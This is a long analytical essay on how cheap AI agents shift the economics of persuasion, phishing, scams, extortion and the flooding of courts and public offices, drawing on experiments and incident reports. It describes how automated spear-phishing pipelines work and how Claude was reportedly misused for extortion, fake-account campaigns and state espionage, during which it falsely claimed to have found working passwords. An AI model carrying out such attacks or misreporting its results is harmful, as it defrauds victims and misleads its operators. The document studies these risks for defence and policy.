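Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems argue. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about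 a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so that row adds up to a slightly different total from the others. The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations.

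The AI won largely by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

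These contests were with individuals, but the scaled human baseline is about organised groups. Each debater typed alone, and the researchers had switched off copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A campaign office could put three people behind one account and give them a library of prepared answers. The experiments don't rule out that such an office could close much of the gap if the AI's advantage lies in how much information it delivers, though the office would have to pay three people for each conversation.

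In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the neutral chat, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They had also objected in advance to tests like this one, because people often give to charity anyway. The result therefore doesn't refute their prediction, but it makes it harder to believe that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

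Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first.

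The experiment's costs show why a better persuader does not automatically have more influence. A canvasser earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which cost a few pence at a mid-range price. The participant was paid about £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. Replacing the canvasser with the AI therefore cut the cost by more than nine-tenths, and nearly all of the remaining cost was paying the participant for their attention. Outside an experiment, a campaign usually has to win that attention without paying for it, from people who would rather be doing something else.

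Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that identity checks may keep AI systems from reaching their intended audience. They add that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so a weak message with a huge audience can persuade more people than a strong one that few read. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in an election cycle, and software lets their volunteers hold conversations with voters by text. An agent that replaces the volunteers can answer everyone who replies, but it can't make more people reply.

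A fabricated crowd would need much less attention from each reader than a long conversation does, because the reader only has to scroll past enough familiar-looking names that agree with one another. The limits on long conversations therefore do little to refute the fears of Schroeder and colleagues, though AI's success in such conversations doesn't confirm them either. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, treats the effect of swarms as still untested. It proposes comparing centrally run accounts, groups of adaptive agents, and mixed teams of people and agents, and measuring whether the public's idea of majority opinion shifts.

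The campaigns uncovered so far are much smaller than those described in theory. In April 2025, Anthropic described an operation in which its model Claude wrote comments for about a hundred fake accounts and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the posts went viral, and nobody measured whether the interactions changed any opinions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, which surveys reports of abuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that AI has mostly sped up what attackers and propagandists were already doing and has rarely given them a new method. However, companies can report only the operations they catch, and a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be among the hardest to catch.

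For influence campaigns, the human baseline is a fairly good guide to how audiences respond, but a poorer guide to who will be able to run a campaign.

### Where the human record may mislead

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and co-authors, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its main argument is that AI will soon start to improve itself and outgrow any comparison with people. If that happens, the record of human organisations will be of little use, but the reason will be AI's superior ability, not the low price or large number of agents.

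Two of its other arguments apply to agents of roughly human ability. One is that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in a study that Alexander and his co-authors cite, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for an institution to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the figure doesn't show how much the doctors used it. That is a fair answer about productivity, where the average user matters, but a weaker one about fraud or propaganda, where a few enthusiasts can do most of the damage.

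In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their reassurance about misuse therefore rests on society's capacity to withstand harm and on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse, because the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that they list as poorly defended tend to adopt new tools late. An attacker could therefore have capable agents years before his targets do.

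The other argument is about the limits of ability. Alexander and his co-authors see no reason why the best human performance should be the best possible, and say that even systems no cleverer than the cleverest people would run many times faster and be "mass-produceable at will." Hackenburg and colleagues' results support them on persuasion. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's. But the AI's lead disappeared at human typing speed, so it seems to come more from speed than from insight.

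Even if agents never surpass people at anything, the baseline of what large numbers of people could already do depends on conditions that held for every human organisation in the record, most obviously the need to pay wages. Because of wages, few groups could direct a hundred thousand people, and police forces and platforms grew used to watching a limited number of large opponents. Cheap agents may multiply the number of opponents even if the largest become no stronger.

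Human organisations also needed people willing to do the work, or guards to make them do it. Some workers refuse, some do the job badly on purpose, and some leave evidence behind, which is how researchers came to read the emails from Zhanggong. Such reluctance and carelessness reduce the harm these organisations do, so an estimate based on that harm will be too low for agents to the extent that agents lack these traits.

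The baseline also depends on people making their mistakes more or less separately. If a thousand clerks apply a confusing rule, some will get it wrong in different ways, so colleagues and customers have a chance to notice. A thousand instances of one model may all misapply the rule in the same way at the same time. Engineers call this a correlated failure. It can happen even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerks on average, and the clerks' error rate can't be used to predict it.

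Finally, recruiting ten thousand workers is slow, so outsiders often hear about the group before the work begins. An operator who starts ten thousand AI instances gives no such warning, and can shut them all down before anyone traces their messages.

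## Attacks that no longer need labour for each victim

The need to pay people limits crime as well as propaganda. A fraudster who writes to each victim personally can reach only so many a day, so he has to pass over nearly everyone. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, worked out the economics of this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) and later papers. His explanation of why most people come to no harm online may no longer hold if agents can do the personal part of the work for a few cents.

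### Why most people escape

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley pointed out that not every internet user can face the attacker that computer security textbooks often describe, who targets one defender and keeps trying until something works. A defender in that position has to block every possible attack. But the internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand people each to deal with. Most users ignored most security advice and still escaped regular harm.

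Herley's explanation is that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain from an attempt, counting the failures, to exceed the average cost, which includes finding the victim and turning whatever he steals into cash. Much depends on how the total cost, C(N), grows with the number of targets, N. In a scalable attack, it grows more slowly than N. Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, is usually scalable, since sending a standard email to two million people costs hardly more than sending it to one million. In a non-scalable attack, C(N) is proportional to N because every target needs fresh effort. Spear phishing, where the attacker researches a person and writes a message to fit, was non-scalable when Herley wrote. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names, which occasionally open a bank account, but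 finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

An attacker who makes an effort for each target reaches far fewer people than a spammer does, so each of them has to be worth more than average. He also has to find them. Suppose that a share d of the population would be profitable to attack, and that he covers his costs only if at least a share T of his attempts pay off. He looks for signs, such as a person's job or address. By Bayes's theorem, when d is small:

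chance that a person with the signs is profitable ≈ d × (share of profitable targets with the signs ÷ share of other people with them)

For this chance to reach T, the signs must be T/d times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Herley takes the case where one person in 10,000 is profitable (d) and one attempt in 20 has to pay (T), which gives a factor of 500. A city of a million people would contain 100 profitable targets. Even if all 100 showed the signs, the attack would pay only if no more than about 2,000 other residents showed them too.

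Few tests are that good. Herley gives mammograms as a comparison. After decades of work on millions of examples, they flag 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of about 14.5 to 1. A criminal starts without examples and has to find profitable victims before he can learn what they have in common. Many people worth attacking therefore escape because criminals can't identify them.

### Broad and deep at once

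Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models end the choice between reaching many people and making an effort for each. They start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack

Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated all their victims alike. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, became popular because almost everyone wants their files back. Something else on the computer might be worth more to a particular victim, but nobody could afford to look for it on a million computers. Carlini and colleagues expect models to make both attacks on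 obscure software and individually tailored demands profitable.

Carlini and colleagues tested the second idea on half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Standard software for finding confidential data cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were passwords, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model is more profitable if a password is worth more than 40 cents. The gap was much wider in some other languages. When they translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the standard software found only 21 passwords, while the model did about as well as in English. Speakers of languages that criminals'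 tools handled badly may have had some protection, which they are now losing.

They then gave a stronger model each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. It correctly inferred from hints scattered over many messages that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and running it on all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox, to find one secret whose owner might refuse to pay. A search of a million pictures from the web, at about a cent each, was no more promising. It found 12 with sensitive financial information, or about one for every $800.

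The researchers had a model examine 200 obscure browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of which were serious. The false alarms would cost an attacker little. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of his takings.

Carlini and colleagues concede that some of these attacks were too expensive to spread widely in 2025, and their argument depends on prices continuing to fall. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, reading a mailbox for secrets will cost about a dollar after two years. At the slower rate that Zhu found for the whole market, it will still cost around ten dollars, too much to spend on a stranger the attacker knows nothing about.

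### What a cheaper attempt changes

The less each attempt costs, the lower the success rate a fraudster needs to break even. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful fraud brings in $1,000. If each attempt costs $40, perhaps for an hour of a skilled person's time, he needs 4% of attempts to succeed. If an agent makes each attempt for $0.50, he needs 0.05%. The last column of the table assumes, as in Herley's case, that one person in 10,000 is a profitable target.

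| Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed to break even | How many times commoner the signs must be among profitable targets |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4% | 400 |
| $5 | 0.5% | 50 |
| $0.50 | 0.05% | 5 |
| $0.10 | 0.01% | 1 (no signs needed) |

Suppose the fraudster can pick out profitable targets as accurately as a mammogram detects breast cancer. In the city of a million, he finds 94 of the 100 profitable targets but also picks about 65,000 other people. At $40 each, approaching them all costs $2.6 million and brings in $94,000. At 50 cents each, it costs about $32,500, and he makes more than $60,000. At ten cents each, he can approach the whole city without selecting targets and still break even.

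The attack is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because each additional target costs another 50 cents. But a low enough cost per target has nearly the same effect as scalability. Each victim suffers an old type of harm, the loss of $1,000 to a swindler, but fewer people can now expect to be left alone. Most people were protected without doing anything because they weren't worth the trouble, and that protection disappears once the price of an attempt is low enough. McKenna and Hartzog count the failure of old assumptions about costs among their signs of a difference in kind, although they have in mind a growing amount of activity, while this case depends on the price of each attempt.

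The calculation works only if the 50 cents covers everything the fraudster has to do for each target and the agent succeeds often enough.

### Models against human fraudsters

In the most recent of the experiments, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written for them using details of their jobs. The emails had four levels of personalisation, from mentioning only the workplace to also using a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious instead. The participants knew that the emails were fake. The survey also included no emails written by people, so it can't show how models compare with human writers.

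The best evidence on that comes from an experiment on real staff. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on the 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, a program searched the web for the person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. It wrote to 3,310 people, and 330 of them, or 10%, clicked the link. About 4% clicked in generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher with experience of phishing also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 got a click. With so few emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but even 16% is well above the program's 10%.

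The researcher's emails were more than twice as likely to get a click as the program's, but they cost far more. The researcher took nearly 12 hours to write the 100 emails. If the researcher earned $30 an hour, that comes to $3.50 an email and about $14 a click, compared with about 3 cents an email and 30 cents a click for the program.

The program might work better for a criminal than it did in the study, because the university had warned its staff that an exercise was coming, and Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware. They chose these because an attacker who wants secrecy would avoid a commercial service. But the university had also set its spam filter to let the messages through, which may have made the program look more effective than it would be in a real attack. The people with the most information about them online were the least likely to click,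 and the emails to them kept fewer of the specific details, so giving the model more to read won't necessarily produce a more convincing message.

A smaller experiment found no gap between model and expert. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked on emails by human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 56% on automated ones that a person had checked, compared with 12% in a control group. But the four groups had only 101 participants in total, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, already reported the same click rates. The 2026 version estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

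A click doesn't by itself earn the attacker money, however, and the frauds that take the most from each victim usually require a long conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an agent that made typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

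This striking result may not hold for professional swindlers, because the human partners were people from the university with six hours of training. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither partner had to find someone willing to listen. The two partners also recommended different apps.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of the scam compounds in South-East Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. They then had to hand each victim over to senior staff, who extracted the money. Insiders said this last stage was too important to leave to a machine, since one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. They also said that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model to run the conversations. But all 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards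 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages.

If such a gang replaced the 87% with agents, about 40 people could do the work of 300. Each remaining worker would deal with nearly eight times as many victims, which is a large gain but far smaller than the eightyfold fall from $40 to 50 cents. The total cost would still grow with the number of victims as long as a person had to finish each fraud. Compounds now drop people who have little money or reply slowly, because winning their trust takes too much labour. With agents, compounds would have less reason to drop these people, but the senior staff would still want to spend their time on the richest victims.

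### Attacks outside the laboratory

At least one criminal has already used a model to tailor demands to victims. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped someone who was using Claude to break into networks and extort money. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Claude worked out which data to steal, how much to demand and how best to write the extortion emails.

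In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The campaign is good evidence that an intrusion now needs less human labour, but weak evidence that ordinary people have lost the protection Herley described. The group still chose its targets, and a state that wants secrets doesn't need each attack to make a profit and could have used more hackers instead.

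Official UK figures don't show the rise in attacks on small firms that would be expected if tailored attacks that need little labour had become common. Small firms were previously not worth the effort. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, the same share as the year before. The figure was 42% for the smallest firms and 69% for large ones. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*.

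The year before that, the British total had dropped from 50% to 43%. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes this mainly to fewer small firms identifying phishing attacks. There may have been fewer attacks, or the messages may have become harder to recognise, since firms can report only what they notice.

American figures are just as flat. In a survey of more than 650 companies by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, four out of five small businesses said they had suffered a breach in the past year, the same share as the year before. The Spokesman-Review's *4 in 5 small businesses had cyberscams last year* reports that 41% of the victims blamed AI. Most of them probably could not tell whether AI was involved, since a good fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

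Reported losses in Canada did rise. Head Topics' *Cybercrime shifts to con jobs as small businesses lose millions* reports that the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre recorded $57.7 million in losses from spear phishing in the first half of 2026, compared with just over $68 million in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 70% higher than in 2025. The centre guesses that people report only 5 to 10% of fraud, so part of the rise could come from more reporting. The total is also not broken down by size of firm.

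There is so far no good evidence that criminals attack small victims more often than they used to. A switch from crude attacks to tailored ones, without reaching more firms, could explain why the number of victims stayed flat while losses rose. But those two findings come from different countries, and the British and American surveys count a firm once whether the email it received was crude or tailored.

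### The limits that remain

Herley thought turning access into money was harder than getting access. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and forwards the money in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice. The shortage of mules is why stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of what was in the accounts, and why the owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. Using agents to steal many more passwords doesn't increase the supply of mules.

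The obstacle is smaller when the victim sends the money. Head Topics reports that fraudsters joined an email conversation between the owners of an electrical firm in Ontario, which has eight employees, and a regular supplier. They wrote from an address with one extra letter and asked for future payments to go to a different account. The owner's wife made five payments over nearly two months, totalling $36,070, and the firm has recovered none of it. Cryptocurrency also helps criminals. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that they laundered more than $75 billion of it through accounts linked to scams in four years. Neither development depends on AI, but both increase the rewards of persuading people to pay, which models can do cheaply. The fraudsters in Ontario still needed a Canadian bank account, however, and each new account gives a bank a chance to notice them.

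Attackers who send the same message to millions of people also attract attention, because it reaches defenders as well as victims. Individually written messages have less in common. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one out of 3,949. The wording did not reveal the attack, but the filter could have caught the emails by their sender names, which the program had reused. An attacker can vary his text at almost no expense, but new web addresses and accounts take money or trouble. If he rents a model, the company that runs it may notice what he is doing, as Anthropic did. He can avoid that risk by running a model on his own computers, but he then has to use a weaker one.

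Competition is the third of Herley's limits, because a visibly profitable attack attracts imitators. In the invented city, one fraudster made about $61,000 from 94 victims at 50 cents an attempt. If a second fraudster approached the same people and the two split the victims, each would make about $14,500. With a third, all three would lose money. But the 94 victims lose their $1,000 in every case, so competition reduces criminals' earnings more than it protects the public. It may even make things worse for people who would never have fallen for the fraud. At ten cents an attempt, fourteen fraudsters could share the same victims and still make a small profit, and about 65,000 of these other people would each receive fourteen believable messages from strangers.

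## Institutions that relied on effort to limit demand

Employers, courts and public offices had a protection much like the one Herley described. Anyone may apply for a job, sue a landlord or object to a building next door, but doing it well used to take an evening or more, which deterred most people. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly estimates that an agent could now write and submit a council tax appeal for about 12p. Most people who send such applications and appeals are honest, which makes the problem harder, because an office can't block them as an email provider blocks fraudsters.

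The evening of work needed to prepare a submission limited how many arrived. It also showed that the sender was serious, since few people spend an evening on a claim they think hopeless. Without the limit, an office falls behind with its work. Even an office that keeps up may pick the wrong people, because it has lost that evidence of seriousness.

### What a good letter used to prove

A letter tells an employer something about its writer only if strong candidates find it worth sending and weak ones don't. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973, and the condition is simple:

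cost to a strong candidate < benefit of sending < cost to a weak candidate

Suppose a carefully tailored letter improves any candidate's chance of getting a job by an amount worth $60. A strong candidate, who understands the work, can write one in an hour. A weak candidate needs four hours to write an equally convincing one. Both value their time at $20 an hour. Then a writing tool cuts the time each needs by 90%.

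| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing by hand | $20 | $80 |
| Net gain from sending | $40 | −$20 |
| Cost with the tool | $2 | $8 |
| Net gain from sending | $58 | $52 |

Without the tool, only the strong candidate writes, so the employer can choose by the letters alone. With it, both write. A letter still costs the weak candidate four times what it costs the strong one, but that is only $8, and the benefit is $60. Employers will eventually notice that the letters no longer distinguish candidates and stop rewarding them. Applicants may have to keep sending them anyway, because leaving one out would look worse than sending one that tells the employer nothing.

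Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found much the same thing in real hiring. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for one-off tasks by sending a short proposal and a price, between $30 and $250 in their sample. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models spread, a proposal that fitted the job one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to prefer better-fitted proposals, because they came from workers who had put in more time, and those workers were more likely to complete the job.

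After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones had taken less time to write.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models, then removed the signal that written proposals gave employers. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The total value that workers and employers got from the market fell by only 1%, so most of the harm came from work shifting from abler workers to less able ones. These figures assume that nothing replaces the proposal. A real employer could set a short test or hold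 an interview, but either takes time. Employers on this site had little other evidence to use, since workers' visible records, including their ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Applicants could always pay someone to write their letters, so the scaled human baseline includes a version of this. But a ghostwriter charges for each letter, so some cost remains. The loss of the signal also depends on how many applicants use the tool. The first weak candidate to use it gains an advantage, while everyone else's letters remain as informative as before. The letters become useless to employers only when most applicants use it. This effect is closer to McKenna and Hartzog's "scale is different" than a simple increase in the number of applications would be.

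### More than an office can clear

When effort no longer limits the number of filings, a backlog grows whenever more arrive than an office can clear. Suppose an office can clear 40 filings a day. If 38 arrive each day, everyone gets a prompt answer. If 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days, 600 filings are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 working days before anyone opens it. Even at 42 a day, the backlog grows, though more slowly, and it keeps growing until the office adds staff or fewer people file.

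An office can fall behind when filings get longer, even if no more of them arrive. If each filing takes 12 minutes to read, the office can read 40 in an eight-hour day and keep up with 38 arrivals. If each takes 20 minutes, it can read only 24, and the backlog grows by 14 a day.

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, was one of the first institutions to face this problem. In February 2023 it received about five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting them (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). Most public offices can't stop accepting submissions.

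Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar cases among public services in 12 countries. From 2,288 candidates, they kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source blamed AI for a surge. These came from 11 of the countries. Submissions had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

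The 84 cases show what officials believe about AI's effects but don't establish that AI caused them. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and several of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Officials can also recognise machine-written prose more easily than a machine-completed form, so the collection may miss cases that don't involve long texts.

The cases also provide little evidence about agents in the strict sense. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents, and in 87% of their cases people easily produced text with a language model and then submitted it by hand. They saw no evidence yet of agents using government websites on their own. So far, the main change is that more people can write a convincing claim. A few cases involve organised campaigns, but one person filing thousands of claims without reading them is still mostly a future possibility.

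### Bug reports without a reward

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws in it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026 in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting."

Stenberg had tried milder measures first, according to LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. He could not restore the effort that bad reports once took to write, so he reduced the benefit of sending them by ending the payments. People who only wanted money no longer had a reason to write, but those who wanted curl to be safe still did.

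The junk did recede. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities back at around 15 or 16%. But the number of reports doubled. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the quality was "way higher than ever before." Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because the models were getting better at finding flaws in the same months.

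Good reports take more work than bad ones. When 15% of reports are valid, someone has to study six or seven long, detailed reports to find one real flaw, and then repair it. Stenberg says he is working more than he ever has, and that his wife has raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in a social media poll, which suggests the trend is widespread but doesn't measure how widespread.

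But this flood is largely good news for curl's users. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026), even before the payments ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The project may publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record. The flaws already existed, but few people had the skill and patience to find them.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

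The best counts come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. Between fiscal years 2005 and 2022, about 23,200 cases a year, or 11% of the total, involved someone without a lawyer. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490, or 16.8% of the total, in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count starts in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, the full-year total would be between 44,000 and 50,000.

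Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, not defendants. It was concentrated in cases where drafting the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with little growth in patent or securities fraud cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI.

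Critics doubt that AI explains the rise in self-represented filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt, which brings people to court who can't afford a lawyer, and to the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that nobody has shown that the people representing themselves would not have sued without AI, and that self-represented filings also grew during the last big recession.

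The recession comparison is weaker than it first looks. Self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to MLex, or by 42% between 2008 and 2012 according to Georgetown Law's reading of Shah and Levy's data. In 2025 they were 79% above their long-run average. The agencies' retreat may well have added to the 2025 jump, but self-represented cases had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% of the total in fiscal 2024, before the new administration took office.

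*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) provides further evidence against poverty as the main cause of the surge. Across about 2.8 million filings, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. If poverty had driven the surge, that share should have risen. The number of plaintiffs with waivers grew, but more slowly than the number without. AI is probably a large part of the explanation, though how large is not yet known.

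Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints that seemed AI-written with others from the same period. He flagged complaints using a combined measure of even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words especially common in AI writing, so people who happen to write that way will have written some of the flagged complaints. He left out complaints on standard court forms, where the signs of AI are fainter.

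| | Flagged complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiffs appearing for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |

A clerk who took dense citations as a sign of a well-prepared case would now often be wrong, and so would an employer who trusted a well-tailored proposal. The high share of newcomers suggests that habitual litigants did not file most of the flagged complaints. Cohen-Sasson says these plaintiffs have gained "access to drafting", which may not improve their chance of a remedy. He adds that a hearing can be worth something even to a person who loses.

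The courts have done little in response, partly because they can't. Congress fixes the number of judges, federal courts may not turn cases away wholesale, and interim guidance from 2024 bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who rank below the main federal judges.

The courts' work has grown faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry is a motion, reply, order or other step on the record, and most take up somebody's time. Entries per case rose by 38% in cases where someone had no lawyer and by 23% where both sides had one, so lawyers are writing more as well.

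Yet the courts were still resolving as large a share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. By the queue arithmetic, either they had spare capacity or judges and clerks were spending less time on each document. The stable durations are consistent with both. Less time per document would be a loss to litigants that counts of open cases would not reveal.

### Form letters that all differ

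Public consultations were flooded with comments years before AI agents existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student used ordinary software to submit more than 7 million of the fake comments under invented names, which is more than any office could read.

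But an office that receives seven million copies of one letter can group the duplicates, read one and count the rest. Language models take away this shortcut because they can make every letter different at almost no cost. Somebody then has to read each one, since any of them might contain a fact that the office is legally bound to consider. If a letter takes five minutes to read, 20,000 identical letters take about five minutes plus the counting, while 20,000 different ones take 1,667 hours, or about 208 working days for one person.

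In June 2025, the agency that regulates air pollution in greater Los Angeles was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the plan came from a platform that uses AI, according to *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026), and the board rejected the plan. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition".

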